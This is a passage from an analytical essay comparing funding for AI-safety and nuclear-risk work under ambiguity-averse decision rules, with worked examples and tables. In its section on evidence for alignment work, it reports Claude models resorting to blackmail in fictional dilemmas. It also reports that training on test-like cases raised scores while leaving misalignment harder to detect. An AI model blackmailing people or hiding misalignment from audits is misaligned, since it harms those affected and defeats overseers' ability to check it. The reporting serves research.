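The disagreement about cost affects how much to spend on prevention, but not the choice between AI and nuclear work, because the budget is the same either way. Lemma 1 applies to that choice if we treat "effort" as moving a dollar from nuclear work to AI work. If both kinds of work remove the same fraction $r$ of their risk, the move changes the chance of survival under each prior by an amount proportional to $r(a-n)$, where $a$ is the AI risk and $n$ is the nuclear risk. Aversion favours AI work if $a-n$ is largest under the priors where the chance of survival is lowest.

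If nuclear risk is known and only AI risk is ambiguous, this condition always holds. A higher $a$ raises $a-n$ and lowers the chance of survival, so any concave φ raises the priority of AI work. Likewise, any concave φ raises the priority of nuclear work if only nuclear risk is ambiguous. The effect can be small, though. Suppose that nuclear risk is exactly 1% and AI risk is either 0% or 2%, with equal weights. The two kinds of work tie under expected utility, and any aversion breaks the tie in favour of AI. But with φ = ln S, the distorted AI risk rises only from 1% to 1.01%. Mild aversion has a noticeable effect only if some prior with a reasonable weight makes survival much less likely than the others do.

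When both risks are ambiguous, aversion to the ambiguity about each one favours work on that risk, and the sceptic's priors don't strictly satisfy the condition. Moving from a nuclear risk of 0.5% to one of 2% makes the world worse and nuclear work more valuable. AI work still gains overall because moving from an AI risk of 0.1% to one of 50% lowers the chance of survival much more. This holds for every φ in the families above, but not for every concave φ. A person who disliked ambiguity only when the chance of survival was between 98% and 99%, and was indifferent to it below that, would give extra weight to the higher nuclear estimate but hardly any more to a 50% AI risk, so their aversion would favour nuclear work.

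If the budget instead reduces either risk by the same fixed amount, AI work still comes first exactly when the distorted AI risk is the larger, but choosing between AI and nuclear work matters much less. With no ambiguity aversion, the sceptic values AI work 0.993 times as much as nuclear work. This ratio rises to 0.998 with φ = ln S and 1.008 with φ = −1/S.

The reason for the shift also differs. With proportional cuts, AI work does more good when AI risk is high. With fixed cuts, its benefit doesn't depend on AI risk, and aversion favors it only because nuclear work does less good if AI will probably cause a catastrophe anyway. The claim that ambiguity strengthens the case for AI safety work itself, and not just its position relative to nuclear work, therefore requires roughly proportional cuts.

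That is a substantial assumption about AI research. Methods that work on a mild version of the problem might do little against a severe one. A project that took two percentage points off a 10% risk but only one point off a 50% risk would widen the gap between the two estimates. Alary and colleagues show that this strengthens the effect of aversion against self-protection in their model. Berger calls effort that increases ambiguity implausible in general, and he is probably right about sprinklers or safer wiring. It is easier to imagine for AI, where the risk may be high because the problem is hard to solve.

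## When it is unclear whether the work reduces the risk

So far, we have assumed that the budget removes a known fraction of whichever risk it is spent on. Nobody knows what fraction AI research would remove. If the effect of the money is as uncertain as the size of the risk, the case for AI work under the maxmin rule becomes much less secure.

### A range for what the money achieves

Let AI work remove a fraction of AI risk that is at least $l_A$ under every admissible prior, and let nuclear work remove at least $l_N$ of nuclear risk. Each option does worst when both risks are at their upper ends and its own effect is at its lower end:

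$$V(\text{AI}) = \big[1 - 0.5(1-l_A)\big] \times 0.98 = 0.49 + 0.49\,l_A$$

$$V(\text{nuclear}) = 0.5 \times \big[1 - 0.02(1-l_N)\big] = 0.49 + 0.01\,l_N$$

If AI work might achieve nothing, it scores 0.490, the same as spending nothing. Nuclear work that is sure to remove a tenth of nuclear risk scores 0.491, so it ranks first. AI work ranks first only if $l_A$ is more than 1/49 of $l_N$. Against a 10% cut in nuclear risk, the break-even is about 0.2%, as before, but the cut in AI risk now has to be guaranteed.

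That bar is lower than it sounds, because only the expected cut in risk matters under each prior. If AI work has a 2% chance of removing a tenth of the risk and otherwise does nothing, its expected cut is 0.2% of the risk. A funder therefore only needs to be sure that the work has at least about a 2% chance of success. Someone who suspects that the whole field is working on the wrong problem may think the chance is lower than that.

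A low estimate of effectiveness also matters only if it is admissible together with a high estimate of AI risk. Suppose the work might be useless if AI risk is 0.1%, but is certain to remove a tenth of the risk if it is 50%. AI work then keeps its score of 0.539.

If AI work could remove anywhere from none to a fifth of AI risk, the α-maxmin rule ranks nuclear work higher for every α, even for people who like ambiguity. Nuclear work has the higher value under the worst prior. It also has the higher value under the best prior (0.9945 against 0.9942), where AI risk is only 0.1% and removing even a large fraction of it is worth little. Yet at the midpoints of all the ranges, AI work does about 26 times as much good. The rankings differ because the rule uses only two priors, one on which AI work fails and another on which there is hardly any AI risk to remove.

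The smooth ambiguity rule penalises doubt about effectiveness far less. Suppose AI risk is 50% and the work is equally likely to remove none of it or a fifth of it, so that the chance of survival is either 50% or 60%. With φ = ln S, this is worth the same as a known 54.8% chance, compared with 55% if the work were sure to remove a tenth of the risk. The doubt therefore reduces the benefit by about a twentieth. With φ = −1/S, the earlier sceptic, who gave a 1% probability to AI risk being 50%, valued AI work 1.49 times as much as nuclear work. If the AI work has even odds of removing nothing or a fifth of the risk, rather than a known tenth, that ratio falls to 1.37, which still favours AI work.

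### Work that makes things worse

Work meant to reduce AI risk could also increase it, for example by making a dangerous system look safe enough to release, so the lower end of its range of possible effects is negative. The table treats nuclear work the same way and scores each option by its lowest expected value.

| Least that AI work removes | Least that nuclear work removes | AI work | Nuclear work | Spending nothing |
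|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.5390 | 0.4910 | 0.4900 |
| 0% | 10% | 0.4900 | 0.4910 | 0.4900 |
| 1% | 0% | 0.4949 | 0.4900 | 0.4900 |
| 0% | 0% | 0.4900 | 0.4900 | 0.4900 |
| −5% | 10% | 0.4655 | 0.4910 | 0.4900 |
| −5% | −5% | 0.4655 | 0.4895 | 0.4900 |

In the last row, the best choice under maxmin is to spend nothing. AI work now comes last because of the same large upper estimate that put it first. Raising a 50% risk by a twentieth of its value does 49 times as much damage as raising a 2% risk by the same proportion.

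Greaves and MacAskill think it "overly pessimistic to insist that success is no more likely than counterproductivity" in AI safety. That is a reasonable view of the best estimate. But a maxmin chooser who gives up on AI work doesn't have to insist on anything so gloomy, since it is enough that they can't rule it out. How confident they need to be depends on how bad failure would be. If success removes a tenth of AI risk, AI work beats a sure 10% cut in nuclear risk when its chance of success is at least:

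- 2%, if failure leaves AI risk unchanged;
- 11%, if failure raises AI risk by a hundredth of itself;
- 51%, if failure raises it by a tenth of itself.

A funder could easily accept the first of these and balk at the last.

Economic theory has a similar result about AI training. In *Training for Alignment*, Gao and Wolitzky (2026) model a developer who trains an agent to behave well in some situations and hopes that its preferences will shift enough for it to behave well in the rest. The best training normally over-corrects, pushing the agent further than the developer wants it to go in the situations the training covers. But if the developer judges training by a sufficiently pessimistic standard, it may be best to under-correct or not to train at all. This result is about how to train a system rather than which cause to fund, but caution leads to inaction for much the same reason as in the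 last row of the table.

Even work that succeeds might do harm if the future it saves turns out to be bad. Some philosophers have argued that, because things could go badly if humanity survives, caution on behalf of future people should make us less keen to prevent extinction. Andreas Mogensen objects to this argument in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*. If the argument has any force, it may count more against nuclear work than against AI work. Greaves and MacAskill point out that in some AI catastrophes a long-lasting civilisation exists either way, so AI work improves the future without affecting whether there is one. This does not apply to AI catastrophes that kill everyone.

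### Catastrophes that nothing can prevent

The people who give the highest estimates of AI risk often do so because they think the problem is very hard, which is also a reason to doubt that the work will help. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) thought most language models of the time were pretty well aligned but was still very worried about later ones. Somebody more pessimistic might think catastrophe is certain no matter how much research is done.

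If the credal set contains a prior like that, every act's lowest value is zero, so maxmin cannot rank AI work, nuclear work and spending nothing, whatever the other priors are. Measuring the difference each act makes doesn't help either, because under that prior no act makes a difference.

The result is different if catastrophe is certain *by default* but avoidable. Suppose AI risk is 100% if nobody acts and AI work removes a tenth of it. AI work scores 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098, while nuclear work still scores zero because the people it saves would still face the AI catastrophe. AI work would score higher with any guaranteed reduction in AI risk, however small.

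Under expected utility, a hopeless prior doesn't affect the choice, because it adds zero to the value of every act. A maxmin chooser could copy this by setting such priors aside and applying the rule to the rest, which seems sensible because it is odd to let a situation in which nothing matters decide what to do. But this doesn't help with priors that are almost hopeless. If AI risk is 99.9% and AI work can't reduce it, the prior isn't quite hopeless, so it still counts, and nuclear work scores 0.000982 against 0.000980 for AI work. The chooser would give the whole budget to nuclear work because of a difference of two millionths. The ranking would flip again if AI work were sure to remove just 0.0002% of the risk.

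A very high upper estimate of AI risk therefore makes the required effect tiny, but some effect is still required. Under maxmin, whether someone thinks AI work has *no* effect or *almost* no effect can matter more than whether they put the risk at 50% or 99%.

### Unnecessary work and insufficient work

Work on preventing a catastrophe can be wasted because the catastrophe was never going to happen or because the work was not enough to stop it. In *Long-termism for risk averse altruists*, Mogensen asked whether risk-averse people should be more or less willing to put the long-term future ahead of sure short-term benefits. For ambiguity aversion, the answer depends on whether the doubt is about the catastrophe happening or about the work being enough to stop it.

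Suppose a good long-term future is worth 100, and a modest project with certain results is worth 1.

- **Sufficient but perhaps unnecessary.** Prevention is sure to work, so it yields 100. The modest project yields 101 if no catastrophe was coming and 1 if one was.
- **Necessary but perhaps insufficient.** Catastrophe is certain without prevention, so the modest project yields 1. Prevention yields 100 if it works and 0 if it doesn't.

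If nothing is known about the odds, a maxmin chooser funds prevention in the first case, because 100 beats 1, and the modest project in the second, because 1 beats 0. Ambiguity aversion therefore favors prevention in the first case and counts against it in the second. This fits the smooth rule's condition that aversion favors an effort only if the effort is worth most under the priors on which things are worst. In the second case, prevention might be insufficient, and it is worth least under those priors.

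In the second case, ambiguity aversion counts only weakly against prevention unless it is extreme. An α-maxmin chooser values prevention at $100(1-\alpha)$, which exceeds the modest project's value of 1 for any α below 0.99. Someone already quite averse, with an α of 0.75, would value prevention at 25.

For AI, I doubt that the second case is the realistic one. One might argue that it is, because we can never be sure that an intervention will be enough but can sometimes be sure that it is needed. But an estimate of 0.1% means that the work is almost certainly unnecessary, while an estimate of 50% means that it may well be needed. The range for $a$ therefore reflects doubt about whether the work is needed, in addition to the doubt about whether it is enough, which is reflected in the range for its effect.

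Buchak isolates the second kind. Her existential insurance lowers the chance of an event with a utility of −100 by somewhere between $0.01 - s$ and $0.01 + s$, so its expected benefit lies between $1 - 100s$ and $1 + 100s$. A steady programme, such as distributing malaria nets, has an expected benefit of 1. With α as the weight on the worst case, the insurance is worth

$$1 - 100s(2\alpha - 1)$$

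Anyone averse to ambiguity (α above one half) therefore prefers the steady programme. If $s$ is 0.005 and α is 0.75, the insurance is worth 0.75. If $s$ is 0.01, the largest value Buchak allows, a full maxmin chooser considers the insurance worthless. Risk avoidance favours the insurance in her model, because it gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, which the insurance makes less likely. A person who avoids both risk and ambiguity could favour either programme.

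The same range of effects can lead to the opposite choice if the doubt is about the size of the danger. In the table's first row, the chance of the bad event is known to be 10%, and the insurance removes between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. In the second, the chance is between 5% and 15%, and the insurance is certain to remove a tenth of it, which is also 0.5 to 1.5 points.

| Source of the doubt | Spend nothing | Steady programme | Insurance | Maxmin choice |
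|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well the work works | −10 | −9 | −9.5 to −8.5 | Steady programme |
| How large the risk is | −15 to −5 | −14 to −4 | −13.5 to −4.5 | Insurance |

A funder therefore needs to know how much of the ambiguity about the benefit of AI work comes from the risk itself and how much from the work's effect on it.

### How far evidence bounds the effect of AI work

Developers can measure whether training changes a model's behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude models behave in fictional dilemmas where they can reach a goal by unethical means such as blackmail. Training one model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing similar temptations lowered its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also contained good ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations,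 in which the model advises users about their own dilemmas, worked as well on the test and better on a broader audit.

This is good evidence that some alignment work helps, including in situations unlike the training. The paper also gives a mild example of work backfiring. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits, so most of the misalignment remained and became harder to detect. A developer who relied on the score might release a worse system than one who had done no such training.

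*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that devised training methods for ten kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But all ten failures already had public benchmarks, whereas the failures that could end in catastrophe may be ones nobody yet knows how to measure.

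*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, is less encouraging. Lindsey reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to catch misbehaviour by reading what they write.

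None of this gives a lower bound on how much of the risk of catastrophe a grant removes. A fall from 22% to 3% on a test could correspond to a large cut in that risk or to none, and Kutasov and colleagues say that aligning superintelligent systems is still an unsolved problem. But the experiments do undermine the extreme view that alignment research cannot affect how models behave outside the cases they were trained on. That is some reason to put the chance of success above 2%, although a pessimist could reply that superintelligence will be different.

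Slowing AI development is another kind of work on AI risk, and forecasters have modelled how much delay it would produce. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and, as a trial, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for AI research. He proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same group's model to calculate how long the waiting periods would postpone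 superintelligence.

To compare these delays with the break-even, suppose that each year of delay removes a tenth of AI risk and that shorter delays remove proportionally less. This assumption is generous if nobody uses the extra time well.

| Measure | Estimated delay | AI risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pause in pretraining | 2–3 days | 0.05–0.08% |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days | 1.0% |
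| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days | 3.5% |

When the upper estimate of AI risk is 50%, a measure has to cause a delay of about a week to match a sure 10% cut in nuclear risk. Both waiting periods achieve this, but the pause in pretraining doesn't. When the upper estimate is 5%, the break-even rises to 3.9%, or about 142 days, and even the 60-day wait doesn't cause enough delay. The figures for the measures' delays are central estimates from a model with wide uncertainty, so a maxmin chooser would have to use lower ones.

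A delay could also backfire. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of AI companies signed in July, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. One signatory warns in a comment that "a bad implementation can make things worse". If only the more careful companies slow down, for instance, the less careful ones may take the lead. Lifland favours pausing AI research while seeking an international deal, but would resume it if the deal failed and China seemed determined to race ahead.

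### What history can say about nuclear work

History helps forecasters estimate the risk of nuclear war, but it helps them much less in estimating how far any particular work reduces that risk. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. There had been no war between nuclear powers before then, and there has been no nuclear war since, so counting wars can't show whether the hotline helped. To detect a 10% reduction in the rate of nuclear war by counting alone, historians would need several hundred wars in each of the periods they compared.

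Researchers who study arms control and crisis communication therefore have to reason about mechanisms, as AI researchers do. Suppose misunderstandings in a crisis account for 40% of nuclear risk, and better communication would prevent a quarter of the wars that start that way. Better communication would then reduce nuclear risk by 0.4 × 0.25, or 10%. If the true shares are 10% and 5%, the reduction is 0.5%. Records of past crises help researchers estimate the first share, because historians can see where leaders misread each other, but estimates of the second are mostly guesswork.

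A channel also has to exist and be used. The US and Chinese governments agreed in November 2023 to reopen communication between their militaries, but were slow to do so. A grant that helps secure such an agreement may change nothing in the next crisis. Nuclear work can backfire too. Critics of disarmament argue that smaller arsenals weaken deterrence, and leaders who trust a hotline to stop a crisis in time may take more risks at the start of one.

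A comparison that gives AI work a lower end of zero should therefore also use a pessimistic estimate for nuclear work, rather than a guaranteed 10%. If that estimate is 0.5%, the break-even for AI work falls from 0.2% to about 0.01%.

Greaves and MacAskill think a billion dollars of carefully targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. Under the worked example's worst prior, that is as good as removing about 0.1% of nuclear risk. A maxmin chooser who accepts this lower bound should prefer nuclear work only if a billion dollars spent there is sure to remove more than that.

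## Minimax regret and dividing the budget

Under the maxmin rules, a funder judges each option by how badly it could turn out. Under *minimax regret*, the funder compares each option with how much better a different choice could have been, and picks the one whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. In the worked example, this rule puts AI work first. It also gives a natural answer when the funder can divide the money.

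### Regret in the worked example

An option's regret under a prior is the expected utility of the best available option minus its own. Its score is the largest regret across the credal set:

$$R(f) = \max_{P \in C}\Big[\max_g EU_P(g) - EU_P(f)\Big]$$

AI work beats nuclear work by $0.1(a-n)$ under any single prior, so the regrets at the corners of the two ranges are easy to work out.

| AI risk $a$ | Nuclear risk $n$ | Regret of AI work | Regret of nuclear work | Regret of spending nothing |
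|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.0019 | 0 | 0.0020 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.0495 | 0.0498 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.0480 | 0.0490 |

A funder who chooses AI work risks a regret of at most 0.0019, against 0.0495 for one who chooses nuclear work.

Regret is the same whether the funder cares about the state of the world or about the difference the money makes, because subtracting the value of doing nothing lowers the values of the best option and the chosen one by the same amount. The disagreement between the two kinds of maxmin chooser therefore doesn't arise under minimax regret.

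The rule also turns out to be very simple when there are two options and every AI estimate can go with every nuclear one. AI work wins if $n_H - a_L$ is smaller than $a_H - n_L$, which rearranges to

$$\frac{a_L + a_H}{2} > \frac{n_L + n_H}{2}$$

The rule just compares the midpoints of the intervals, 25.05% for AI and 1.25% for nuclear war. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) gives the same condition for a planner who must choose one of two medical treatments and knows only a lower and an upper bound on how well each works.

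Because only midpoints count, widening an interval without moving its midpoint doesn't change the ranking. In the earlier case where both intervals have a midpoint of 1%, each option has a largest regret of 0.0015, so they tie. In practice, ranges for small probabilities rarely widen evenly because they can't extend below zero. Someone who starts from 1% and widens the range to 0.1% to 10% moves the midpoint to about 5%, which favors funding AI work under this rule.

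Halpern and Leung (2018), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, define regret differently. They compare an act with the one that would have been best given the actual outcome, then average over outcomes under each prior. A funder of AI work has regret only if nuclear work would have saved the world, which has probability $0.1n(1-a)$. The largest regrets in the worked example hardly change (0.0020 for AI work and 0.0498 for nuclear work). But each now depends mainly on the *upper* end of the other risk's range, which breaks the tie in the equal-midpoint case and gives AI work the smaller regret, 0.0015 against 0.0020. Comparing an act with the best choice under each prior instead seems a fairer test, because a funder can hope to learn the right probabilities but not which outcome will occur.

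### Weights and extra options

Minimax regret ignores how plausible each prior is, just as maxmin does. The earlier sceptic, who was 99% confident that AI risk is 0.1%, would have to act as though it were 25%.

Halpern and Leung soften the rule by weighting each prior's regret before taking the largest. The weights run from 0 to 1, and the most plausible prior gets 1. If all the weights are 1, this is ordinary minimax regret, and if all the weight falls on one prior, it is expected utility. If the sceptic's 0.1% gets a weight of 1 and their 50% gets 1/99, the largest weighted regret of nuclear work drops to 0.0005 while that of AI work stays at 0.0019, so nuclear work comes first. AI work comes first again if the weight on 50% is above about 0.04, on either definition of regret.

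Evidence can change these weights. Halpern and Leung's method multiplies each weight by the probability of the observed outcome under its prior, then rescales all the weights. This works well for a coin that can be tossed repeatedly, but it is slow for AI. The probability of the whole period passing without an AI catastrophe was 0.999 under the low estimate and 0.5 under the high one. If that happened, the relative weight of the high estimate would only halve, and the money would already have been spent.

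A common complaint about minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change how the others rank. Halpern and Leung give the example of a delivery robot that has dropped its cupcakes and can carry on, go back for new ones or stop to check the damage. Checking ranks first because its maximum regret is 4,999, while the other two have 10,000 each. Adding a fourth option that doubles the stakes of carrying on raises the maximum regret of checking to 14,999 but leaves carrying on at 10,000, so carrying on now ranks above checking. The fourth option has a maximum regret of 20,000, so the robot still wouldn't choose it.

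In the worked example, a new option can't reverse the ranking of AI and nuclear work. To do so, it would have to create a large regret for AI work under a prior where nuclear work does better, and both risks are 2% or less under any such prior. That leaves less than 0.04 to gain, so AI work's regret there would stay below the 0.0495 that nuclear work already has under another prior. With narrower ranges, the reversal is possible.

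### Splitting the money

So far the whole budget has gone to one risk. Suppose instead that the funder can give a share $x$ to AI work and the rest to nuclear work, and that each share buys a proportional part of the gain. (Cutting both risks at once also brings a small bonus, at most 0.000025, which the calculations below leave out.)

*Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski 2009) illustrates the case for splitting with an invented epidemic. Everyone has caught a fatal disease, and exactly one of two treatments cures it, but nobody knows which. Taking both is fatal. A health agency that gives everyone the same treatment saves either the whole population or nobody, whereas one that gives each treatment to half the people is certain to save half. Manski thinks there are reasonable arguments for either policy.

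Dividing the budget achieves part of the reduction in the probability of extinction that each kind of work offers, which protects the funder against being wrong about which risk is larger.

Under minimax regret, the funder should choose $x$ so that the two possible mistakes cost the same. If AI risk is the larger, the money that went to nuclear work is misplaced, at a cost of up to $0.0495(1-x)$. If nuclear risk is the larger, the cost is up to $0.0019x$. Setting them equal gives

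$$x = \frac{0.0495}{0.0495 + 0.0019} \approx 0.963$$

so AI work gets about 96% of the budget. As *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) explains, the best choice between two options under this rule is always a mixture as long as each is better under some admissible prior. The largest regret of the mixture is the product of the two separate regrets divided by their sum, or 0.00183 here.

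| Upper end for AI | Share to AI work | Largest regret with the split | Largest regret of the better option alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 44% | 0.0008 | 0.0015 |
| 5% | 70% | 0.0013 | 0.0019 |
| 50% | 96% | 0.0018 | 0.0019 |
| 95% | 98% | 0.0019 | 0.0019 |

The share of the budget changes gradually as the upper end of the range changes, which helps when people disagree about what the upper end should be. A funder who would accept 2% but not 5% would adjust the split rather than move the whole budget.

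At an upper end of 50%, however, splitting the budget brings little benefit. Giving 4% to nuclear work lowers the largest regret by 0.00007, but if the midpoints are right, it loses about 0.0009, more than ten times as much. At an upper end of 2%, the split helps much more because the two possible mistakes are then about equally bad.

World-level maxmin leaves no room for a split in the worked example, since AI work is best under the one prior that counts.

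Difference-making maxmin does divide the money, in a lopsided way. With a share $x$ for AI work, the gain over spending nothing is

$$0.1\big[xa + (1-x)n - an\big]$$

The part of the gain that depends on AI risk is $0.1a(x-n)$. When nuclear risk is at its lowest, 0.5%, giving AI work half a percent of the budget ($x = 0.005$) makes that part zero, so the gain is the same whatever AI risk turns out to be. This share also maximizes the guaranteed gain, raising it from 0.00025 to 0.0005.

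Spending half a percent of the budget on AI work could double the guarantee because, if AI risk is 50%, that share does as much good as the rest of the budget spent on nuclear work.

The same small share removes an oddity from the earlier case, where all the money had to go to one risk and difference-making maxmin favored AI work again once the upper end for AI passed about 80%.

| Upper end for AI | All to nuclear work | All to AI work | 0.5% to AI work |
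|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00025 | 0.000098 | 0.0005 |
| 95% | 0.000025 | 0.000098 | 0.0005 |

The last three columns show the guaranteed gain. At 95%, spending the whole budget on nuclear work is nearly worthless in the worst case, but the funder can fix that by moving the same 0.5% to AI work and leaving the other 99.5% where it is. The switch back to AI work therefore depended on making the funder choose all or nothing.

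The rule is still sensitive to the lowest estimates in the ranges. If the funder accepts Grilo's near-zero estimate for nuclear extinction and keeps 0.1% as the lowest estimate for AI, the best share for AI work rises from 0.5% to 99.9%. A funder who splits the budget therefore still has to decide which sceptics to believe.

### When ambiguity aversion favours a split

Buchak worked out when an ambiguity-averse donor should divide money between two charities whose chances of success are unclear. If the two probabilities don't constrain each other, both could be at their lowest together. The ambiguity of a mixed gift is then the sum of the ambiguity of its parts, and under α-maxmin a mixed gift is never better than both pure gifts, for any α. If a low probability for one charity goes with a high probability for the other, the two partly offset each other, and a mixed gift can be best. This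 might happen, for example, if the optimistic estimates for the two charities come from rival scientific models.

Suppose there are only two admissible priors for AI and nuclear war, $(a, n)$ = (0.03, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.03). Someone with these priors knows that one risk is three times the other, but not which.

| Spending | Value at (0.03, 0.01) | Value at (0.01, 0.03) | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
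| All to AI work | 0.9633 | 0.9613 | 0.9613 |
| All to nuclear work | 0.9613 | 0.9633 | 0.9613 |
| Half to each | 0.9623 | 0.9623 | 0.9623 |

Spending nothing scores 0.9603, so the even split doubles the guaranteed improvement. If each risk can instead be anywhere from 1% to 3%, regardless of the other, the worst prior puts both at 3%. All three ways of spending the money then score 0.9438, so splitting it no longer has any value as a hedge.

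The link that matters here is between the *probabilities*, since the catastrophes themselves are independent within both of the priors above.

The half-percent share under difference-making maxmin is only an apparent counterexample. The worked example lets any AI risk estimate go with any nuclear one, but the gains are still linked, because nuclear work does the least good when AI risk is high, which is when AI work does the most. In Buchak's model, by contrast, the gains from two charities add up.

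### How the two risks are linked

Whether the probabilities constrain each other in reality depends on how AI affects the chance of nuclear war, and the evidence on that is mixed.

One way AI could affect the risk of nuclear war is through the systems that warn of an attack and help leaders respond. According to Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, AI could reduce false alarms by comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or by spotting a faulty sensor. It could also mislead officials who trust it too much, or miss the political context that makes a launch harmless. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) is more pessimistic. It warns that AI will shorten the time for human judgment and that leaders under stress tend to believe a machine's output when it is presented confidently.

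It is unclear how far militaries have brought AI into their nuclear systems. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, think nuclear uses of AI are a lower priority at the Pentagon, and note that China and the United States agreed in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no leader would hand over the decision to launch, and cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. But even if humans control the launch, AI can have considerable influence before it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* points to intelligence analysis, targeting and decision support, all of which shape what the person deciding believes.

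This first link mostly widens the range for nuclear risk, because AI might make warning systems better or worse. If the link doubled the upper end of that range to 4%, the share of the budget for AI work under minimax regret would fall from 96% to 93%. The link ties nuclear risk to AI risk only to the extent that both depend on the same thing, such as whether people can tell when an AI system is unreliable. A forecaster also has to count a nuclear war set off by a faulty AI warning as either an AI catastrophe or a nuclear one, not both.

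Rivalry is a clearer common cause. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race between the United States and China would make both war and loss of control more likely. Each side would have a reason to cut corners on safety. Each might also fear that the other was about to gain a permanent advantage, perhaps by finding its submarines or building a working missile defence. Even if unfounded, such fears could make it quick to strike in a crisis. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a game-theory model from RAND, the two countries would do best economically by cooperating, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Someone who expects an intense race should therefore raise their estimates of both risks.

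AI could also make war less likely. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced systems might monitor arms control agreements, reduce misperception and help countries make binding commitments. If the systems capable of this are also the ones most likely to escape control, nuclear risk is low when AI risk is high.

To see how much these links could matter, take the extreme versions, in which only two priors are admissible.

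| Link between the risks | Admissible priors $(a, n)$ | World-level maxmin | Minimax regret | Difference-making maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Every pair in the ranges | 100% | 96% | 0.5% |
| They rise together | (0.001, 0.005), (0.5, 0.02) | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| One rises as the other falls | (0.001, 0.02), (0.5, 0.005) | 100% | 96% | 3.4% |

The percentages are AI work's share of the budget. Rivalry moves the set of priors towards the second row, and AI that keeps the peace moves it towards the third. Neither changes which risk gets most of the money under any of the rules. World-level maxmin doesn't hedge even in the third row, because a 50% AI risk makes the world so much worse that the prior containing it is the worst one however the money is spent.

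The true set is probably closest to the first row, because much of the disagreement about AI risk is about how hard it is to control a superintelligent system, which has little to do with nuclear risk. People who disagree about control could agree completely about the risk of nuclear war.

If rivalry drives both risks, a funder may also be able to work on the rivalry itself. Under world-level maxmin, a programme that removed about 9.8% of both risks would match AI work that removed a tenth of AI risk alone. Under difference-making maxmin, which otherwise favours nuclear work, a joint programme would need to remove only 8.3% of both to match the best split of the budget. It is unclear whether any programme could achieve either reduction for the same money.

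### Other people's money

Donors rarely control all the money in a field. Buchak points out that other donors' spending is part of the status quo, so someone who cares about the state of the world should hedge across all donors' combined spending rather than only their own.

Suppose other donors have already paid for a 10% cut in AI risk, and take the same two priors as before, on which one risk is three times the other. A new donor with an equal budget gets a worst-case value of 0.9642 by giving everything to nuclear work, against 0.9632 by dividing the gift evenly. Giving everything to nuclear work balances the combined spending, even though no donor has split a gift. When existing funding is lopsided, a small donor would therefore hardly ever divide a gift to maximize the worst-case value.

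Donors who care about the difference they themselves make ignore other people's gifts when they hedge, which may be why so many people spread small sums over several charities. Donors who use minimax regret also ignore other people's gifts when gains are proportional to spending. Other people's spending then adds the same amount to each of the donor's options, so it cancels out of the regret, and every donor gives 96% to AI work regardless of what others give.

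Gains probably aren't proportional to spending over large sums, because the first grants in a field tend to go to the best projects. So every donor, even one who is indifferent to ambiguity, has a reason to look at what others have funded.

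## Discounting AI estimates or taking precautions

Most people who argue about AI policy don't use a formal decision rule. Sceptics hold that estimates of AI risk are too uncertain to act on, and advocates of precaution hold that nobody should risk a catastrophe they can't rule out. Both appeal to how little anyone knows about the probabilities, but ambiguity aversion alone isn't enough to justify either conclusion.

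### Why the AI estimates may be too high

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor point to the lack of past AI catastrophes to count. They also argue that a good track record can't show that a forecaster's estimates of this risk are reliable. If one forecaster always gave the true probability of an event, and another did the same but never went below 1%, the second would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000, yet their scores would hardly differ. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell which was better under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

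Under the first of those rules, a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, while one who gives 1% to an impossible event loses almost nothing. A forecaster who can't decide between 0.01% and 1% therefore has a reason to report the higher number. Because of this and the selection effects among forecasters, Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that even the superforecasters' figures may be far too high.

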